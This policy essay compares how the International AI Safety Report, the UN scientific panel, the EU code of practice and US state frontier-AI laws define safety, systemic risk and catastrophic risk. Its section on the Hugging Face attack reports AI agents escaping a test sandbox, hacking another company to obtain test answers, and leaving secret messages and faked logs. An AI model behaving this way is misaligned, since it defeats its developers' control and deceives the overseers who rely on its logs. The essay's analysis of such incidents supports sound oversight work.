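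The section on reliability is about invented facts, faulty code and misleading advice. On jobs, Bengio and colleagues report that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They stopped collecting evidence in December 2025, so these findings do not cover 2026 models.

The new section on human autonomy is perhaps the least related to mass death. It covers people who think less critically because they rely on AI, or who accept its output without checking it. It also covers companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness. The addition of this section suggests that the aim was not to keep only catastrophic risks.

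Manipulation could in principle become catastrophic, but the evidence in the 2026 edition is more modest. In one experiment with trivia questions, conversations with an AI system shifted people's beliefs by 17 percentage points, and conversations with other people shifted them by 9. Outside the laboratory, only about 1 percent of the content that social media users or platforms flagged as misleading was classed as AI-generated. According to the International AI Safety Report, this gap exists partly because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and because people in real life usually hear competing views.

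### "Emerging risks" at the frontier

The 2026 edition covers what it calls "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio says that the scope was narrowed after extensive consultation, but not who was consulted. He gives two reasons: rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty there is high, and a narrower Report would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel. The Report also notes that the Bletchley Declaration singled out particular safety risks at the frontier, while recognizing wider effects on fairness and privacy.

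The first reason rests on what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they have enough evidence, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait, the harm may come first. The dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, so a summary of the evidence helps most there. On this view, a minister can turn to a large existing literature on discrimination by algorithms but has much less to read on whether AI agents will evade oversight.

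This is a reasonable use of a hundred experts' time, but it does not fully explain which topics they kept. The 2025 edition separated established harms from risks for which evidence was still emerging. The established harms were scams, sexual imagery, unreliable answers, bias and privacy violations. The emerging risks were large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. A report on emerging risks in that sense would have dropped all five established harms, but the 2026 edition dropped only the sections on bias and privacy.

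Their new definition partly explains this, since a risk at the frontier can already be causing harm. Fraud gets easier as models improve. In one study, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Bias does not obviously get worse as models become more capable, although Bengio reported in 2025 that researchers were still finding subtler forms of it.

The decision to cut environmental risks is harder to explain, because energy use rises with the size of training runs, as figures in the 2026 edition show. Market concentration is also a frontier issue, because building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies can afford. The focus on the frontier therefore can't justify all six cuts, and most of the justification has to come from the second reason, that someone else would cover these topics.

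### What the UN panel has published

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations, the panel's mandate is to produce an annual scientific assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, with shorter thematic briefs where it sees a need. The panel has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Its two chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

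The panel published its first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July 2026, after the narrower Report had come out in February. IISD, a think tank that reports on UN meetings, says the panel presented its findings in Geneva that July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

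The preliminary report covers five of the six dropped topics in some substance.

| Topic | Focus in the 2025 edition | Coverage by the UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Prejudice in model outputs, unequal allocation of resources | Discrimination as a human rights issue, and bias as a failure of alignment |
| Research divide | Lack of computing power in poorer countries | Extensive, including languages, skills and a country's influence over how AI develops |
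| Market concentration | One fault in a shared system could disrupt many hospitals or banks at once | Mainly dependence, high prices and political power |
| Environment | Energy, water and raw materials | The same, with emissions and electronic waste |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data, deliberate inference of private facts | Mainly surveillance and mass data collection, including by companion apps |
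| Copyright | Use of creative works in training, legal uncertainty | Passing mentions |

The panel is strongest on the divide between countries. It reports that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15 percent and the rest of the world 10 percent. It also cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions on AI governance. According to the panel, a country that relies on foreign models may have access to AI but little say over its safeguards. The 2025 edition had a similar section, but this one covers in more detail what such countries could do, such as pooling money and computing power.

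Neither the 2026 edition nor the panel covers copyright in much depth. The panel says that legal clarity on copyrighted training data could attract investment, and asks how copyright law will adapt to AI, but it does not assess the evidence as the 2025 edition did. It could still take up the subject later. The briefs it has planned so far include one on AI and the environment and one on AI and child safety.

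The panel often covers the other topics only briefly. Its preliminary report has 46 pages before the references, which also cover medicine, schools, farming, the economy and the benefits of AI. The six sections that the Report dropped took up nearly as many pages on their own. The comprehensive report in 2027 may go into more detail, but for now the 2025 edition, although nearly two years old, is probably the better source for a reader who wants a detailed international review of the evidence on bias in general-purpose AI.

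### How well the two bodies divide the work

The Report is now the narrower of two overlapping assessments. The United Nations panel's report also covers frontier risks, including loss of control, cyberattacks and models that behave differently when they detect a test, and it cites the 2026 edition of the Report on some of these topics. Besides Bengio, two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, worked on the 2026 edition as senior advisers.

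Unlike the Report, the panel is also limited to non-military matters by its founding resolution, so it leaves out autonomous weapons and any military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

In one passage the panel groups risks much as the 2025 edition did. It lists bias, deception, flattery and loss of control together as failures of alignment, cases where an AI system's behaviour departs from human goals and values. This is a substantive reason to keep bias next to loss of control. If both come from the same difficulty in getting a model to do what people want, research on one may help with the other, and separating them could hide that. The argument depends on how much the research methods overlap, which the panel does not examine.

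A foreword to the 2026 edition also points towards a wider scope. In it, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, writes that for India and the global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion. He calls for fair access to computing power and data, a subject close to that of the research divide section, which the writers had just removed. He does not criticize the removal, and he supports the edition's work on dangerous capabilities. But a government that shares his view of safety would probably miss the research divide section more than the one on copyright.

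People who know these documents only by their titles could also think that experts had decided bias was not a safety problem. The topics have moved from a "safety report" to a document about "opportunities, risks and impacts". At the Geneva meeting, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one theme, and AI divides and human rights were two others.

Bengio and colleagues describe a change in the Report's focus and refer readers elsewhere for the rest, but they don't offer a new definition of AI safety. The change is therefore good evidence of what this group thought most needed its attention in 2026, but weak evidence of what the term means. Anyone who cites the 2026 edition to show that the ten people don't work on AI safety is mistaking a decision about scope for a definition.

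## The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

Companies that sell the most capable AI models in the European Union must by law assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines that term broadly enough to include discrimination and loss of privacy. The code of practice that many of these companies use to show compliance is narrower in effect. It requires them to assess four risks, most of them potential catastrophes, and lets each company decide, at least at first, whether any other risks qualify.

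### Systemic risk in the EU's sense

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduce the definition from Article 3(65) of the Act. A risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
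3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the firms that build on it and their customers.

Safety is one of five items in the second condition, so the word has a narrow sense here, much as it does for NIST. Fundamental rights in EU law include freedom from discrimination and the protection of personal data. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, gives examples that include major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".

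The International AI Safety Report calls a harm "systemic" when it comes from the wide deployment of AI, however capable the systems are. The same harm can therefore be systemic in one document and not in the other.

| Example | Category in the Report | Systemic risk in the EU's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps a group build a biological weapon | Malicious use | Yes |
| People can no longer shut down a model | Malfunction | Yes |
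| Many firms adopt AI and hire fewer junior writers | Systemic risk | Only if the risk is specific to the most capable models |
| Users of companion apps become lonelier | Systemic risk | Only if the risk is specific to the most capable models |
| A model gives thousands of employers biased hiring advice | Malfunction in 2025, no section in 2026 | Disputed |

The 2026 Report uses "systemic risk" for problems such as AI's effects on jobs and people's dependence on chatbots, while the EU's code of practice uses it for dangers such as weapons and hacking. If a developer announced that it spent most of its safety budget on systemic risk, readers of the two documents would understand different things. The documents differ even though Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups that wrote the code.

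### The four compulsory risks

Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code over nine months, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for developers of general-purpose models, while the "Safety and Security" chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk as the EU defines it. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties under that chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

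Signing the code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance in another way.

Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks:

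- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or acquire.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

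Weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks would fit within a catastrophic-risk boundary. Manipulation extends beyond it, because an AI-run disinformation campaign before an election can count even if nobody dies. Samwald and colleagues limit manipulation to "strategic" distortion, which excludes a chatbot's unintentional errors. They also mention exploitation based on protected characteristics, so a campaign that sent false voting dates to an ethnic minority would probably count. The biased hiring model would not, because nobody is using it to mislead anyone.

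For each of the four risks, a developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers evidence, tests the model, estimates the risk and keeps monitoring after release. It then compares the result with risk tiers it has set and justified itself. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete the process at least once before the model goes on the market, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own.

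### How a developer identifies other risks

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, as the EU defines them. Samwald and colleagues describe this search in the code's second commitment and first appendix, roughly as follows.

1. **List the candidates.** The developer lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to draw on a set of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment, animal welfare (strictly, "non-human welfare"), concentration of power, false content and sexual images made without consent. It also considers past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
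2. **Examine the nature of each risk.** Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the three conditions in the legal definition. Six more are contributing factors: the risk grows with capability, grows with reach, develops quickly, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.
3. **Examine its sources.** These include capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and a model's tendencies, such as discriminatory bias or hallucination. They also include circumstances, such as the number of users.
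4. **Decide which candidates are systemic.** The developer adds these to the four compulsory risks.
5. **Write scenarios for every risk on the final list** and put each one through the full assessment.

Suppose the developer that employs the ten people who reduce bias in hiring advice follows these steps. Discrimination goes on the initial list because it is one of the examples. The conditions on market impact and spread seem to be met, because thousands of employers use the advice and any firm that builds recruitment software on the model may inherit its bias. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the wording of that condition allows two answers. The developer could strike bias off the list at step 4 because much weaker models also discriminate, or keep it on the grounds that employers would hand over decisions on this scale only to a very capable model.

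The developer has a reason to prefer the first answer, because each extra risk means more scenarios, tests and evaluators. The main check on the developer is the AI Office, to which it must report how it carried out the process. If the developer keeps bias on the list, the ten people will work under a chapter titled "Safety and Security", even though the Act's definition mentions safety and fundamental rights separately.

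### Discrimination in the four versions of the code

At first, the code of practice required signatories to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The AI Office released the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to Flynn, a lawyer at Arthur Cox. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, listed six systemic risks from the draft, including large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories had to base their risk assessments on the draft's list, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

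| Version | Compulsory risks | Status of large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Compulsory |
| Second draft, open for comment until January 2025 | Five | Compulsory |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four | Developers must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) had five compulsory risks because it counted automated AI research under loss of human oversight. As an example of discrimination, it gave the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people. The ten people's work fits that description almost exactly. Privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent were already in a lower tier of risks, which signatories promised only to consider.

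The Commission presented the third draft on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). In this draft, the drafters moved discrimination to an optional list of risks, alongside privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected to the change in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The final code partly reversed it by requiring signatories to consider discrimination when they compile their candidate risks, but did not return discrimination to the compulsory list.

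### The dispute over the demotion

Several of the lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission in March 2025. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wrote that "fundamental rights and democracy are not voluntary" (DutchNews, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025). The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in the drafting, records that it also objected. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected too, and had disliked the choice of compulsory risks since the first draft.

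The drafters were the main defenders of the demotion. Groups including the 5Rights Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute answered three arguments for it in a letter to the Commission, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

The drafters' case rested partly on convenience. They had written that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The groups replied that only one of those frameworks made a meaningful attempt to address human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. Convenience explains the drafters' choice, but it is a weak legal justification, because lawmakers set the duty in the Act and a company's earlier policy can't reduce it.

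Defenders also argued that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model, so the firms that build the products should deal with it. This is partly true of hiring advice, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it. But the groups pointed out that such risks also depend on how a developer trains and tunes its model. If a hundred recruitment firms build on one biased model, it makes little sense for each to find the same fault separately.

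The most serious argument was over how to read the Act. The drafters held that a risk counts only if it results from frontier capabilities. The chairs stood by this requirement in July 2025, calling it the core of the definition and urging the Commission to enforce the duties only for such risks. The groups answered that a model can also fall under the Act because of its impact, and cited the lawmakers' view that the definition did not need to be narrowed further by severity. On that view, capability helps determine which models the Act covers, but their developers must then assess every large risk to rights.

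The literal wording favours the drafters' reading, because "specific to" is in the binding article, while discriminatory content appears only in the preamble. Their second draft weakens their case, though. Oliver and colleagues said they had used specificity to high-impact capabilities as a criterion for choosing the compulsory risks, and discrimination was one of the risks they chose. They may have corrected a mistake in the third draft, but the Act's text evidently did not require the narrow reading. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle which reading is correct.

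The groups also cited the 2025 edition of the Report as evidence of an international consensus, since Bengio had called biased outputs a well-established harm in it. That argument would be less persuasive now because the 2026 edition has no section on bias.

Politics may also have played a part. Fortune (2025) reported heavier lobbying by American AI companies and pressure from the Trump administration. Twelve European industry associations called the third draft "encouraging" but still insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. They objected to paperwork, so this shows pressure for a lighter code rather than a campaign against the rules on discrimination.

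The final version satisfied at least some critics. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act and joined the March protest, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that he and his colleague Michael McNamara called the result a balance struck despite lobbying and geopolitical pressure.

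### Bias and privacy in other EU rules

The Act deals with biased hiring more directly in its rules on high-risk AI systems. These rules protect health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the text published by the Council of the EU. They apply to particular uses of AI, including recruitment, so they cover a small firm's CV-sorting software even if it is far less advanced than frontier models. Among other duties, the supplier of such a system must check its training data for possible bias.

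The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules were due in August 2026 when the code's drafters argued that product makers could handle risks to rights. The delay leaves sixteen months in which the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk but nobody can enforce the high-risk rules on bias.

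Other laws partly fill that gap. Discrimination in hiring is illegal whether or not an employer uses AI. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It covers developers who train models on personal data and employers who process applications, and it restricts fully automated decisions about people.

The ten people could therefore help their employer obey several laws without doing anything that counts towards the duties on systemic risk. If the employer sells its own recruitment tool, their work will help it meet the high-risk rules from December 2027. If it sells only the underlying model, most of those duties will fall on its customers.

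Intimate images made without consent did not become a compulsory risk in the code, but the Omnibus later banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Help Net Security, the Commission's list of large-scale harms that developers must address included "threats to fundamental rights" as well as the four compulsory risks, so the Commission's public position is wider than the code's compulsory list.

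The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked how they complied with copyright rules.

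Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but described the subject as safety and security. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. This may explain the difference, since a single round of requests could have covered both subjects. The requests did not mean that the Commission had found any company in breach.

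The Commission's strongest words concerned loss of control and cyberattacks. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that when asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

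The copyright requests are the only reported actions on general-purpose models that clearly fall outside the four risks, and they enforce a separate duty that does not depend on systemic risk. None of these accounts mentions an action on discrimination or privacy under the systemic-risk rules, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the Commission has not named the companies and the accounts only outline its questions. Mätzler's extra questions concerned Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks, so the AI Office may have asked developers how they ruled out discrimination.

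The Commission has used a law other than the AI Act to investigate a harm to fundamental rights from generative AI. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after sexualized images manipulated with X's Grok tool appeared on the site.

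## US state laws that define catastrophic risk by numbers

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most capable AI models, and all three use nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The definition also covers only a short list of causes, which probably excludes more harms than the figures do. The EU's code of practice names four risks that developers must assess but sets no such figures.

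### The definition in SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a harm that meets three conditions:

1. It leaves more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or costs over $1 billion in damaged or lost property.
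2. It arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be intangible, so stolen trade secrets could count towards the billion dollars. A fall in a company's share price would not count, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity and information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this type.

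Biased hiring advice does not meet the third condition. Even if a million rejected applicants together lost more than a billion dollars in wages, the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped human control. The ten people who reduce that bias are therefore doing work that SB 53 does not require of their employer.

The law's figures describe possible harm, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, including those from models they use only internally. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes "systemic risk", a term it defines differently.

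Events that have already happened come under a separate term, "critical safety incident", which determines what a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
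- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An evaluation designed to provoke this behaviour does not count.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

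### From SB 1047 to three similar laws

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) uses the term "critical harm", sets the damage threshold at $500 million, and refers to "mass casualties" without giving a number. It also covers a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and has a general clause for other grave harms of comparable severity.

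State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, turned SB 53 into a transparency measure in July 2025. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the approach as "trust, but verify". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of the definition required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final version lowered the threshold to more than 50 and kept only "single incident". It therefore covers smaller disasters, but makes it harder to count harms that a model causes over weeks or months toward the total.

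According to the Assembly committee, legislators also responded to opposition by removing a requirement for independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm.

New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted a rewrite based on California's law, with a few stronger provisions. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the new text, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker then signed SB 315 on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*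 (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the California and New York laws.

The Illinois deadlines in the table come from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
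| Human harm | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | Same | Same |
| Must it be one incident? | No, a series of cyberattacks can count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causes | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes with limited human oversight, comparable grave harms | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes, evading control | Same | Same |
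| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The auditors will still check a company's work against the shared definition of catastrophic risk, so the audits add scrutiny but don't expand the kinds of harm covered.

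### Colorado and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addressed everyday harm and set no minimum number of victims. It would have required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including in hiring. The ten people's work would have helped their employer and its customers meet that duty.

The Colorado AI Act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It will require companies to give notice, keep records and provide human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024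 AI law*. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, however, that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that it also drops the annual impact assessments and that the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Other laws against discrimination still apply to employers, but Colorado no longer has a statute that imposes a separate duty to prevent biased AI decisions.

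The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in 2022, was never binding. The first of its five principles is "safe and effective systems", and the second is protection from algorithmic discrimination. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, reads the safety principle as covering discrimination, bias and other unintended harms from a system's normal use. The separate principle on discrimination complicates this reading. The Blueprint seems closer to NIST's framework, in which bias and safety are separate but related concerns that both matter.

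Wang's comparison with SB 1047 is still useful because a model might meet that bill's standard of safety but fail the Blueprint's. An example would be a hiring model that unfairly rejected women but could not help anyone build a weapon. A model that met the Blueprint's standard might also still cause a critical harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers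 to the test. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself.

The attack closely matches the causes listed in SB 53, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the agents evaded their developer's control. It can reasonably count as a single incident, since the agents were working together towards one target. But the harm was too small to meet the law's threshold. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries, and the financial damage seems to have been far below a billion dollars.

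The attack was therefore not a catastrophe under SB 53, but it might be evidence of a catastrophic risk. Agents that can attack Hugging Face in this way might also attack a hospital network or an electricity grid. If OpenAI concluded that such an outcome was foreseeable and material, it would have to address the risk under its framework, even if it had no duty to report the attack.

Whether it had that duty depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena rule out three of the four kinds, because they require actual harm such as bodily injury. That leaves deception of the developer, which they break into three elements:

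- **Deceptive techniques.** They thought the agents might have met this one, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** They thought this was arguably met, because OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking and did not plan for an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, and this attack was a long way from mass injury.

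Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, the research organization METR published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. It is now much easier to argue that there was deception than it was when Snow spoke. Whether the requirement of increased catastrophic risk was met is still open to dispute, so the state's conclusion is defensible but looks less secure than it did.

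Arnold and Llerena object that the clause in SB 53 requires a report only if the model has already deceived its developer or become more dangerous, even though officials often need a report to find out whether either has happened.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The bill defined a safety incident as an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, among other things, a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user" or a critical failure of controls. The attack involved both, and the bill did not require deception or injury. Lawyers could still have argued over whether the attack demonstrably increased that risk.

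Newsom's office replied that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated. On 18 September, Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including a requirement to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). New York and Illinois copied the definitions, so they may face the same question. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), argues that California's implementation choices will matter across the United States and abroad.

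### Sexualized images made with Grok

In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating X over Grok images that sexualized people without their consent. Applying SB 53 to this case requires assuming that the model behind Grok was large enough for the law to cover it.

More than 50 victims would not be hard to find, but SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so it is unclear whether each of them suffered one. A court might include severe psychological harm or limit the phrase to bodily injury.

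The single-incident condition is harder to meet because many people made many images, and each request looks like a separate act. A prosecutor could argue that the incident was the release of one badly protected feature, but the statute requires an incident in which the model itself does one of the things it lists.

The images clearly do not fit any of the listed causes. Grok did not help with weapons. It did not evade anyone's control either, since it gave users what they asked for. Creating an intimate image is not a cyberattack or one of the four listed crimes. Someone could use an image for extortion, but that person, not Grok, would be committing the crime. Even if SB 53 lowered its threshold to one victim and dropped the single-incident condition, it would still exclude the images.

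They also meet no part of the separate definition of a critical safety incident. The table shows how both definitions apply to what happened in each case.

| Clause of SB 53 | Hugging Face attack | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| *Harm at the level of a catastrophic risk* | | |
| More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No | Possibly, if psychological harm counts |
| Single incident | Yes | Probably not |
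| Listed cause | Yes, cyberattack and evading control | No |
| *Critical safety incident* | | |
| Access to or theft of weights, with death or injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that came true | No | No |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | No, since nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | No |

Vice President Kamala Harris had raised this kind of case around the 2023 summit in Britain. Wang quotes her question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes: "is that not existential for her?" The question applies to SB 53's choice of causes as much as to the size of its threshold, because the law would not cover such threats however many women received them.

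### The case for fixed thresholds

Legislators can argue that the numbers make clear which outcomes a company needs to plan for to obey the law. "Mass casualties" in SB 1047 might have meant 20 deaths or 2,000, while "more than 50" is a definite threshold.

Even with a numerical definition, a developer still has to decide whether a risk is foreseeable and material, and whether human oversight was meaningful. Arnold and Llerena's doubts about the Hugging Face attack concerned deception and increased risk, and no figure in the law could have resolved them. The numbers are also hard to revise. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

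In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They left open further legislation if smaller companies' models became dangerous. The law spares smaller companies mainly through its thresholds for computing power and revenue, which determine which companies have duties. The threshold for harm reduces the number of risks that those companies have to assess and report.

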